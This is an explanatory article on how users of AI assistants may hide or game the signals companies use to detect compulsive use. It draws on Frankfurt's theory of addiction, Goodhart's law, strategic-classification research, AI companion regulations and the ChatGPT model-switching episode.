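# How users game or conceal signs of compulsion once an AI assistant acts on them

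## What compulsion signals are and how AI assistants act on them

Some companies that run AI assistants try to detect compulsive use and respond with a reminder to take a break, more guarded replies, or a switch to a more cautious model. A compulsion signal is anything observable that a system takes as evidence of compulsive use, such as repeated failed attempts to stop. Friction is anything the system then adds to make continuing harder or slower. Users who learn which signals lead to friction can change what they show, which makes the signals less informative. Gambling operators and makers of screen-time software had the same problem earlier. Much of the evidence comes from gamblers and users of screen-time software, because research on AI assistants is recent and mostly qualitative.

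A woman who chats with an assistant for five hours a night may be drafting a novel with it or enjoying the company, and think the evenings well spent. Or she may have promised herself, for the fourth night running, to stop at ten, and still be typing at two. The usage log looks the same in both cases. To know whether she endorses what she is doing, someone would have to know what she thinks of her own wish to continue.

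### Frankfurt's addicts

The usual vocabulary for describing compulsion comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People want things, such as a drink or another hour of conversation, and they also have desires about those desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. For example, someone can want a drug and also want not to want it. Frankfurt used this idea to compare addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins anyway, he feels it as a force that moves him against his own will. The willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and he would try to get it back if it began to fade.

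Frankfurt's comparison depends on a narrower idea than second-order desire. This is the second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor might want to feel a craving so she can understand her patients, but have no wish to take the drug.

Hours of chat measure only consumption, which can't distinguish a willing addict from an unwilling one because both may take the same drug in the same amounts. Longer hours don't reliably show that a user is unwilling, since a contented user with a free evening may well chat longer than an unhappy one who keeps trying to leave.

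The example has an awkward consequence for anyone building a detector. Compulsion and endorsement are not opposites. The willing addict could not stop if he tried; he just never tries. So a system that looks for people who can't stop and a system that looks for people who wish they could will flag somewhat different users. Friction is easier to defend for the unwilling user, because it takes the side of something she wants herself. For the willing user the defence has to rest on harm, and she may dispute the harm. (Frankfurt also described a "wanton" addict, who has no view about his desires either way. Plenty of people with a five-hour habit may never have asked themselves the question.)

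### The signals

Companies and researchers therefore look at more than hours spent, and some of the signs they use are much better than others at identifying unwilling users.

Failed attempts to stop are probably the best signal of compulsion. A person who deletes an app and reinstalls it two days later, or who announces a last conversation and returns the next evening, has acted on a desire to stop and failed, which a willing addict never does. Stated regret is more direct, since "I wish I didn't do this every night" expresses a second-order desire. But one such remark at two in the morning may reflect tiredness more than a settled view.

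Neglected obligations, such as missed sleep or unfinished schoolwork, show that use has harmful effects, but not that the user minds them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts about relationships with AI chatbots. A language model had classed all the posts as relevant to teenagers. They found accounts of disrupted school and social life alongside accounts of comfort and support. To distinguish problematic use from merely frequent use, they point to a perspective from earlier research that looks for negative consequences, loss of control, and valued activities crowded out. Of these, only loss of control comes close to Frankfurt's question.

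Exclusive attachment is the sign that companies have described most plainly. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the example of a concerning pattern is a user who is attached only to the model and whose relationships, well-being or duties suffer as a result.

Another signal is distress when access ends. Some ChatGPT users panicked at the loss of GPT-4o, an older model, and started building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Some users of AI companions, which are chatbots built for friendship or romance, similarly grieve when an update changes their companion's personality (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). This distress is easy to see but hard to interpret, because people grieve for things they value, and the willing addict would also be distraught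 to lose his supply.

### The friction

The mildest friction is a reminder. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing prompts to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. Stronger forms make the user wait, cap their time, or hand the conversation to a more cautious model, as ChatGPT does with some sensitive conversations. The assistant's replies can also change. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when a user seems emotionally reliant. In OpenAI's example, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The reply includes thanks, a statement that ChatGPT is there to add to what people give and not to replace them, and a question about what makes these conversations feel easier. A user who came for uncritical company will probably experience this as friction, but other users may not.

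By February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had announced that adults would soon also be able to name a trusted contact.

Anthropic took another route with its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (July 2026) describes a dashboard where users can review their activity, set quiet hours, and schedule a reminder after a certain amount of time. Users can dismiss the reminders, and Anthropic describes no attempt to detect compulsion. In Frankfurt's terms, the feature lets a person record a second-order desire in advance ("I don't want to be here after eleven") and leaves her to decide whether to act on it.

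Whether a compulsion signal triggers the friction matters more than whether the friction is a soft reminder or a hard limit. Unlike friction that a user sets for herself, or that everyone meets after the same number of hours, friction triggered by a signal involves a judgement about her state of mind. That gives her a reason to care about what the system detects.

### What OpenAI measured

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company reported more than 900 million weekly users the following February. If the share of users stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

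The 1.35 million figure estimates how many users show concerning patterns of engagement, not how many are compulsive. It is based on a taxonomy, a detailed written guide that separates these patterns from healthy engagement. The published summary mentions exclusive attachment and neglected obligations, but not failed attempts to stop or whether the user minds. OpenAI expects that its estimates may change materially as the taxonomy and methods develop and users' behaviour changes.

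More than 170 clinicians helped with the work in the post, and those who scored ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The figure does not measure agreement on whether a user was reliant, which OpenAI did not report. Even 71–77% is modest, since two raters choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time.

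Most of the remaining results are also about the quality of the assistant's answers. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut undesired responses to emotional reliance by about 80% in live traffic. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations, automated grading put the updated model at 97% compliance with the company's guidelines, against 50% for its predecessor. These figures are good evidence of how ChatGPT replies in conversations that OpenAI has already classified as showing emotional reliance. OpenAI published a warning about the accuracy of that classification but no figure for how often it is right.

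### Rare conditions and false alarms

The warning concerns the tension between precision, the share of flagged users who really have the condition, and recall, the share of users with the condition who are flagged. OpenAI wrote that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. It compared the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a disease affects one person in 10,000.

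The reason is the base rate, the share of all users who have the condition. Suppose a detector catches 90% of compulsive users and wrongly flags 2.5% of everyone else. If it screens 100,000 people, the share of flagged users who are compulsive depends almost entirely on how many of the 100,000 are.

| Base rate | Compulsive users | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
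| 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 2,475 | 27% |
| 0.15% | 150 | 135 | 2,496 | 5% |

Every row uses the same detector. For recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). As *b* shrinks, false alarms come to make up most of the denominator, so precision falls.

A company can demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone, which lowers *f* and usually lowers recall too. How much evidence it should demand depends on what the flag triggers. A mistaken reminder irritates the novelist for a second, but a mistaken time limit makes her lose the evening's work. At the two lower base rates, most of the people who meet the friction, and so have a reason to dodge it, are not the people it was meant for.

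### What the law requires

China has written a compulsion signal into national law through its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they have been in force since 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, study tools and question-answering services that don't involve such interaction.

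Article 18 of China's AI companion rules requires two reminders with different triggers. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a provider that discovers a tendency towards excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user, by a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from an AI. The provider must also remind all users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), makes both reminders depend on signs of dependence. The full text sets no such condition for the two-hour reminder, and Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* also treats that reminder as applying to everyone.

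The friction that dependence triggers is thus rather weak, because it corrects a belief that many dependent users don't hold, that the companion might be a person. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users felt guilt, grief or distress even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

The duty to detect dependence is also weak. An earlier draft told providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The final Article 18 takes effect when a provider "discovers" a tendency, but the Measures don't define dependence or say how to look for it, so a provider that looks less carefully will discover less. Article 10 does require providers to be able to warn of over-dependence, but Just Security points out that the safety assessment they must file doesn't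 score dependence as its own category. Some of the largest platforms avoided having to detect dependence by closing their custom companions.

American state laws on companion chatbots focus on timed reminders and suicide prevention. California requires a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, along with safeguards against content about suicide and self-harm. New York requires operators to detect suicidal ideation and to remind users that they are talking to a computer. Laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027, address acute harms and, for minors, manipulative tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment. Just Security does not describe a duty to detect dependence in any of the four states' laws.

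### Finding reliance in transcripts

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a provider could detect compulsion, using real conversations from companion apps rather than general assistants. The researchers analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out any that were purely role-play. From the research literature, they drew up a list of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. Three to five people coded each transcript turn by turn, and a label was kept if a majority agreed on it.

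At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' turns. Five transcripts accounted for three fifths of the coded turns.

The 63.2% is not a rate of compulsion. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and the most frequent was sharing one's private life, which the woman with the five-hour evenings would do by mentioning a bad day at work. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, and they found observable harm linked to the AI relationship in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. The figure is also compatible with OpenAI's 0.15%, because companion apps attract people who want a relationship and the 14 behaviours seem to cover far more than OpenAI's taxonomy does.

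Nguyen and colleagues then asked three open-weight language models to spot the behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup met their standard, based mainly on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. This is encouraging but calls for some caution, because the researchers picked the best of many setups using the same examples on which they scored it. They also built test sets with one positive example for every four negatives (the 20% row of the table above). In the actual conversations, letting the AI judge emotionally important matters, one of the better-detected behaviours, appeared in 87 of 12,726 turns, or 0.7%. At that rate, a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on the test sets would drop to about 20% precision if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. It might do better, because half the negatives in the test sets were deliberately difficult. Nguyen and colleagues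 warn against reading their scores as precision in real use, and they argue that a system should need stronger evidence for more intrusive actions.

No setup found any instance of two of the fourteen behaviours: users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people, and compulsive return, the behaviour closest to a failed attempt to stop. Compulsive return appeared only once in the whole collection, and the human coders agreed on it least. Transcripts therefore contain very little of the signal that may best distinguish between Frankfurt's addicts.

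That result may reflect the limits of transcripts more than how people behave. Compulsive return shows up over days and weeks, but among the 63 participants whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered a tenth of a day. A company with months of account records would see much more of it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that long-run usage patterns and users' own reports are better evidence of compulsive use.

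Their conversations date from August 2023 to August 2025, before the detectors existed, and no reminder or limit depended on the detectors' results. The most guarded users may be missing, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to donate any conversations. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the detectors on users who had a reason to hide signs of compulsion.

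## Why a signal loses value once it has consequences

Once a company adds friction in response to a signal, users have a reason not to show it. Economists and computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s and have fairly precise results about when a signal remains informative. They mostly studied exams, loans and spam, so their results need some adapting to apply to AI assistants.

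### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to lose its value once it brings people rewards or penalties, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". People have since applied the law to several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

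Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever people are selected using an imperfect measure. Hours of chat after midnight reflect compulsion, but also night shifts and newborn babies, so a company that selects the users with the most late-night hours also selects many shift workers. If compulsion and everything else contribute equally to the variation, and both follow a bell curve, a user who scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points above average in compulsion. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy the measure is can allow for the noise.

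How much value a signal loses depends on the errors in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the measure is the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak effect if the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, then among the highest scorers, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. Hours of use could easily have errors like this, because the accounts with the most hours may belong to whole families, or to people who leave a session running all day.

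Extremal Goodhart happens when someone applies a pattern outside the range where it held. Among people who chat for one to three hours a day, longer use might correlate with more regret. A company that extends this pattern to people who chat for ten hours is guessing, since many of them may be housebound or may use the assistant all day at work. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.

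In causal Goodhart, the company's own intervention breaks the link between the signal and compulsion. Suppose the company counts closing the app and returning within ten minutes as a failed attempt to stop. It then introduces a break reminder, and contented users start closing the app for a short break and reopening it a few minutes later. The count of failed attempts rises, even though these users never tried to stop.

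Adversarial Goodhart is the variant that involves gaming, or changing what the system observes without changing the condition it is meant to detect. A user who learns that the company treats stated regret as a warning sign may stop mentioning it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one version of this with the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Friction similarly gives users a reason to appear well even when they aren't.

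*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The first objection is fair here, because a company that knows only that users will game a signal can't tell whether its remaining flags will be better or worse than before.

### A model of hiding

In a simple model, a user hides a signal when *qL* > *k*, where *q* is the chance that showing it brings on friction, *L* is the loss if it does, and *k* is the burden of hiding it, including the nuisance and any discomfort about deceiving. Stronger friction raises *L*, so it leads more people to hide. Few people would go to any trouble to avoid a reminder that takes a second to dismiss, but more would do so to avoid a nightly lockout.

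Some compelled users hide, and so do some others. Suppose the company flagged *T* compelled users and *F* others before anyone hid. If a share *g_c* of those compelled users and a share *g_n* of those others now hide, the company flags *T*(1 − *g_c*) compelled users and *F*(1 − *g_n*) others.

Hiding multiplies recall by (1 − *g_c*), so recall falls whenever *g_c* is above zero. Precision depends on the ratio of compelled to other users among those still flagged, which is now

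(*T* / *F*) × (1 − *g_c*) / (1 − *g_n*).

This ratio falls only if *g_c* is greater than *g_n*. If both groups hide at the same rate, the company flags fewer people, but each flag is as informative as before.

Take 1,000 users, of whom 100 are compelled. The signal fires for 80 of the compelled users and for 90 of the others.

| *g_c* | *g_n* | Compelled users flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Recall | Compelled share of unflagged users |
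|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 80% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 20% | 32 | 72 | 31% | 32% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 48 | 54 | 47% | 48% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 64 | 36 | 64% | 64% | 4.0% |

In the second row, 66 people hide, and 48 of them are compelled. This raises the share of compelled users in the unflagged group from about one in 42 to about one in 13. A company that assumes unflagged users are healthy will therefore be wrong about three times as often.

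The company may also think things are going well when there are still 100 compelled users. The number of flagged users has dropped 39%, from 170 to 104, as it would in a successful programme. To know whether its friction works, the company needs a measure of compulsion that doesn't trigger the friction.

Precision can fall so far that a flag becomes weak evidence that someone is *not* compelled. If 95% of the flagged compelled users hid the signs and none of the others did, 4 of the remaining 94 flagged users would be compelled. That is about 4%, compared with 10% of all users.

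The bottom row of the table is more encouraging, because hiding by people who aren't compelled helps the detector. When the novelist hides her long nights, the company correctly leaves her alone. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a formal version of this asymmetry, in which strategic behaviour harms the classifier only when it comes from people who should not get the favourable result. Even in the bottom row, though, the company misses 36 compelled users, up from 20.

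### Do compelled users hide more?

Compelled users likely have more reason than others to hide the signal. They value access more, so they lose more when friction interrupts them, and they probably set off the signal more often. If hiding takes some effort to set up but little to repeat, someone who would otherwise meet friction five nights a week gains much more from it than a novelist who would meet it twice a year.

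Compulsive users may not always hide the signs, because hiding often takes forethought. A person who acts on impulse may not think about the detector until the assistant has already intervened. An unwilling addict in Frankfurt's sense may not want to hide at all. At three in the afternoon she may be glad that something will stop her at midnight and do nothing to prevent it, although by midnight she may feel differently. A willing addict has no such mixed feelings and would hide as soon as it was worth the trouble.

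However, clumsy gaming doesn't always help the detector. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misjudge how much each feature counts. An institution can end up worse off with such people than with perfectly rational ones, even though they are worse at gaming, because some qualified people do too little and miss the threshold while some unqualified people do more than they need to and get through. In the paper's user study, participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. With an AI assistant, a contented user might misjudge what the company looks for and keep getting flagged, while a compelled user might avoid being flagged by hiding everything she can think of.

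Whether *g_c* is larger than *g_n* probably depends on how much time and planning hiding takes. If it takes only a few seconds, impulsiveness doesn't get in the way, and the compelled user's stronger motive should make *g_c* larger. The gap should be narrower, and could reverse, if hiding takes days of planning.

### Spence's signalling model

Some signals stay informative even though people have strong reasons to influence them. The classic example comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which workers know how productive they are and employers don't. As Kurlat and Scheuer describe the model, education is purely wasteful but harder for less productive workers. Suppose that a degree raises lifetime pay by 10 units, and that the effort of getting one is as bad as losing 6 units of pay for an able worker and 14 for a less able worker. Only the able worker gets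 the degree, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even though everyone knows she got it to raise her pay.

The model depends on a condition economists call single crossing, which means that the people the employer wants to reward can produce the signal more easily than others can. When this condition holds, people can game the signal without destroying any information.

In Spence's model, able workers want the employer to identify them, but many compelled users don't want the company to identify them. The signal would stay informative in the same way only if compelled users found it harder than everyone else to look free of compulsion.

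Spence's condition, that a signal must be harder to send for people who lack the quality it indicates, can hold when a user has to stop using the assistant to avoid friction. If the only way to look free of compulsion is to stay away for a week, a user with a mild habit can do it easily, while a compelled user will struggle unless she spends the week on another service. The condition will usually fail when she only has to appear to have stopped. Keeping quiet about her regrets, for example, is about as hard for her as for anyone else, and she gains more from it.

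### Muddled information

A signal would lose information even if compelled users were no more inclined to hide than others, because some people are better at hiding. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability. An observer who sees only the final action can't tell how much of it comes from each. As the stakes rise, or the action becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

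In Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides on a later paper, gaming ability includes a person's skill, how much she gains from a better outcome, and how willing she is to cheat. By this definition, a skilled user with scruples may have less gaming ability than an unskilled one who is desperate to keep chatting.

That later paper is *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), in which Frankel and Kartik used a simple linear version of the model. Adapted to people who want to push their reading down, it is

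*x* = *η* − *mβγ*,

where *x* is what the company observes, *η* is the user's natural behaviour, *γ* is her gaming ability, *m* is how easy the signal is to manipulate and *β* is how strongly the company reacts to it. If everyone had the same *γ*, the company could add the same amount back to each reading and lose nothing. The damage comes from differences in *γ*.

Suppose that natural behaviour and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and set *m* to 1. The readings then account for 1 / (1 + *β*²) of the variation in natural behaviour. That share is 100% when the company doesn't react (*β* = 0), 80% when *β* is 0.5, 50% when *β* is 1, and 20% when *β* is 2. Because stronger reactions make the readings less informative, Frankel and Kartik advise reacting less strongly than the data would justify.

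The signal loses more value if the people with the most to hide are also the best at hiding it. At *β* = 1, a correlation of 0.5 between *η* and *γ* cuts the figure from 50% to 25%, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 75%. This is the same comparison as the one between *g_c* and *g_n*, but for a signal that comes in degrees.

Frankel and Kartik also found that letting more observers see people's actions can leave the original observers with worse information. If an AI company shared its compulsion flags with parents or insurers, users would have more reason to hide signs of compulsion, and the company itself would then know less.

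*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment that estimated how hard people found it to change their recorded phone behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. People could also change their outgoing communications more easily than their incoming ones, and simple measures, such as average call length, more easily than complex ones, such as how much call length varied. Users of an AI assistant may likewise find it easier to change a single remark than a pattern spread over months.

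Higher stakes can also make a signal more informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, examined a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. Score gaps between richer and poorer students were wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if richer families paid for test preparation. But the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at university.

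A plausible explanation is that the students who prepared the most were also more likely to do well later, so preparation made the scores better predictors. A compulsion signal would improve in a similar way if contented users were better than compelled users at hiding signs of compulsion. But unlike test preparation, which may teach a student something useful, hiding compulsion leaves a user as compelled as before.

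### Correcting for gaming

A company that expects gaming can try to allow for it. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their features in response to the rule. The field's founding paper, *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; final version 2016), opens with the example that the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

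Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his features, at a cost that both players know. He does so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth to him, which is the *qL* > *k* rule with *q* equal to 1. Jury wants to classify him by his original features, so it has to choose a classifier that does this even after he has changed them.

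Suppose a company wants to add friction for anyone with more than 20 late-night sessions a month, and knows that every user would hide up to five sessions to avoid it, but no more. The company can set the limit at 15. Anyone with 20 sessions or fewer can get down to 15, but someone with 21 can only get down to 16. The friction therefore affects the same people as a limit of 20 would if nobody could hide anything.

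*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) states the general result that gaming need not reduce the best accuracy a designer can reach if the designer can anticipate how people will respond, at least when the cost of gaming depends only on how far people shift their measured behavior. Correcting for gaming still harms some users. In the example, those with 16 to 20 sessions were never a concern, but they now have to hide some of their use to be left alone, a kind of cost researchers call social burden.

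How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each state has a fixed price and moving to a higher-priced state costs the difference, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For general costs, they proved that even a reasonable approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

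The bigger difficulty is that companies don't know how many sessions users would hide. If users would hide up to eight, people with 21 to 23 sessions avoid the friction. If they would hide only two, people with 18 to 20 sessions face it when they shouldn't. If some users would hide eight and others two, the company makes both mistakes, and no single limit would prevent both.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld worked out how much accuracy a classifier can lose when its designer guesses the costs wrong. For any two different cost functions of the type they study, there is a population for which a classifier that is perfect under one is no better than a coin toss under the other. They also examined a more ordinary case than this worst one, with two groups whose features follow bell curves. If the dividing line lies two standard deviations from the centre of each group, a designer who knows the costs misclassifies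 2.3% of people. According to their formula, a wrong guess that shifts the line by one standard deviation raises this to 8%, and a shift of two standard deviations raises it to 25%.

With many features, even tiny errors in estimating how hard each one is to change can push a good classifier towards chance. Errors about the easiest features to change do the most harm, because a small mistake there greatly alters how far users are expected to move. If the company assumes that hiding is easier than it is, its rule will demand more hiding than harmless users can manage. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case error across a range of plausible estimates.

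Rough corrections can still help. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, deliberately using a cost function that was only approximately right. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. A company with a rough idea of how hard it is for users to hide signs of compulsion may do better than one that ignores the problem, but it can't be sure how accurate its flags are.

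A yes-or-no signal is harder to correct because there is no limit to lower. In the example of the 1,000 users, even if the company knew that 60% of the compelled users it would otherwise have flagged were hiding, it would not know which of the 896 unflagged users they were.

### Adjusting the rule over time

A company that runs an AI assistant can watch how users respond to a rule and change it, which many public institutions can't do. But recent work suggests that repeated adjustment causes its own problems.

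Acting on a signal can change how hard it is to game later. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models an institution whose rule this year affects how hard gaming will be next year, in ways the institution can't fully predict. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In numerical experiments, some of which used admissions data, a classifier that accounted for this effect did worse in the first round but better overall. An AI company that acts on one signal could similarly make that signal easier to hide later, as users get more practice.

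*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models how lenders and borrowers adjust over many rounds as they copy whatever strategies have been doing well. Unqualified borrowers can fake their information with little effort or improve their finances with more. When lenders retrain their algorithms faster, faking by unqualified borrowers can come to prevail. Improving the detection of fakes worked better, and could lead borrowers to improve their finances. In the compulsion case, improving would mean using the assistant less, so friction is most likely to help where cutting down is easier than hiding.

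Making a signal harder to game can also lead to more gaming. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) compares markets where a score sets a price, such as the terms of a loan, with markets where a ranking allocates a fixed number of places. In the first kind, partly cleaning up the score can increase gaming, because people in the market trust the score more and so more depends on it. This happens when most of the variation in the score comes from gaming. When the number of places is fixed, a clean-up never increases gaming.

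A company can impose friction on any number of users, since locking out one doesn't spare another. A company that improves a poor detector might therefore feel confident enough to replace its reminders with lockouts, and its users might then hide signs of compulsion more than they did before.

Most of these models assume users know the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) instead let the institution announce several possible rules and keep the real one private. They assume people are cautious and change their features only if the change would work under every rule on the list. Suppose a company says it looks at either late-night use or repeated returns, but not which. A cautious user has to hide both, and many will decide it isn't worth the effort.

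A longer list suppresses more gaming, but that doesn't always help the company. It also discourages harmless users from hiding the signal that got them wrongly flagged, even though hiding it would correct the company's mistake. Hikri and Rosenfeld found that accuracy is generally highest somewhere between full disclosure and full secrecy.

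## How users learn what sets off the friction

AI companies have described the signals that trigger friction only in general terms, so users who want to avoid it have to work out the details. They notice that the assistant's replies have changed, guess why, test the guess by writing something different, and tell other users what happened.

Users usually guess what sets off the friction from what researchers call a folk theory, an informal idea of how an algorithm works. Even a wrong theory can change what a user shows. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), which is about how people shape their recommendations, describes earlier research in which users acted on folk theories, and warns that an algorithm may misread what they do as a result.

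### ChatGPT's model switching

In September 2025, ChatGPT users went through all of these steps. The friction was a switch to a more cautious model, triggered by emotional content rather than compulsion. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon move some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer thinking before they answer.

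ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched, but some noticed. According to The Decoder, one user documented a switch and others got similar results. Another user's technical review found that ChatGPT often redirected emotional or personal messages that seemed harmless. Late that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. He wrote that a switch could happen when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025), which is much broader than acute distress and close to what users had already worked out.

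Turley also explained that the system decided message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A user could therefore test a guess about what caused a switch within a minute. If the signal built up over a month instead, she would get only about twelve results a year, and she would probably have changed several habits between results.

The complaints appeared partly under the hashtag #keep4o, which users had started in August 2025 when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of the earliest posts, from before the switching began. Posts that described losing a choice also tended to protest about users' rights. Lai connects this with research on reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has openly taken away, which can lead people to look for workarounds or mobilise others.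 If the same applies to friction, an unexplained switch gives users a reason to investigate even if the new model's answers are no worse.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 4,540 (7.9%) were mainly about OpenAI's interventions in the model's behaviour, including switching, safety mechanisms and changes to the system's configuration. In 5,746 posts, users asked OpenAI to stop or reverse such interventions, or to repair their effects. In 3,563, they objected to stigmatising portrayals, such as descriptions of GPT-4o users as addicted or delusional.

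These figures show that many people knew about the interventions and disliked them, but not how many changed their messages to avoid a switch, which none of Wu's categories covers. The posts also come from people who cared enough about GPT-4o to use the hashtag, and accounts averaged nearly ten posts each. GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and Wu has so far published only partial reliability checks, which don't cover the categories used here.

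In December 2025, OpenAI dropped automatic switching for free users. Storyboard18 reported that this removed the safeguard for sensitive conversations, and that OpenAI considered its newer GPT-5.2 Instant good enough for them. Users' anger may have contributed, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* points out that the change also saved the company money.

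### What people do when they know the rule

ChatGPT's users had to infer the rule, but Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when they are told how an algorithm will use their behaviour. They describe their paper, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, as the first large behavioural study of the question.

They built a music player and recruited 750 people. They analysed results from 657, after excluding technical failures, failed attention checks and extreme results. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random, so listeners' actions didn't affect which song came next.

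Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the musical taste of the general population. In the first session, everyone behaved as they would on their usual music service. Before the second, the researchers told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a control group nothing about the algorithm.

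People who heard about likes and dislikes rated 2.9 more songs than the control group, while people who heard about listening time rated 3.0 fewer. The first group averaged 11.7 ratings, about 80% more than the second group's 6.4, although their instructions differed by only a sentence or two. Expecting recommendations added 3.6 ratings on average.

Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but people who read the instructions about listening time still rated fewer songs, even though those instructions didn't mention likes. The information also had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations, which is a bigger problem for Cen and colleagues. If participants were only trying to get better songs, those who expected recommendations should have reacted more strongly.

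The information didn't significantly change average listening time, perhaps because pressing a button costs nothing while sitting through a song takes minutes.

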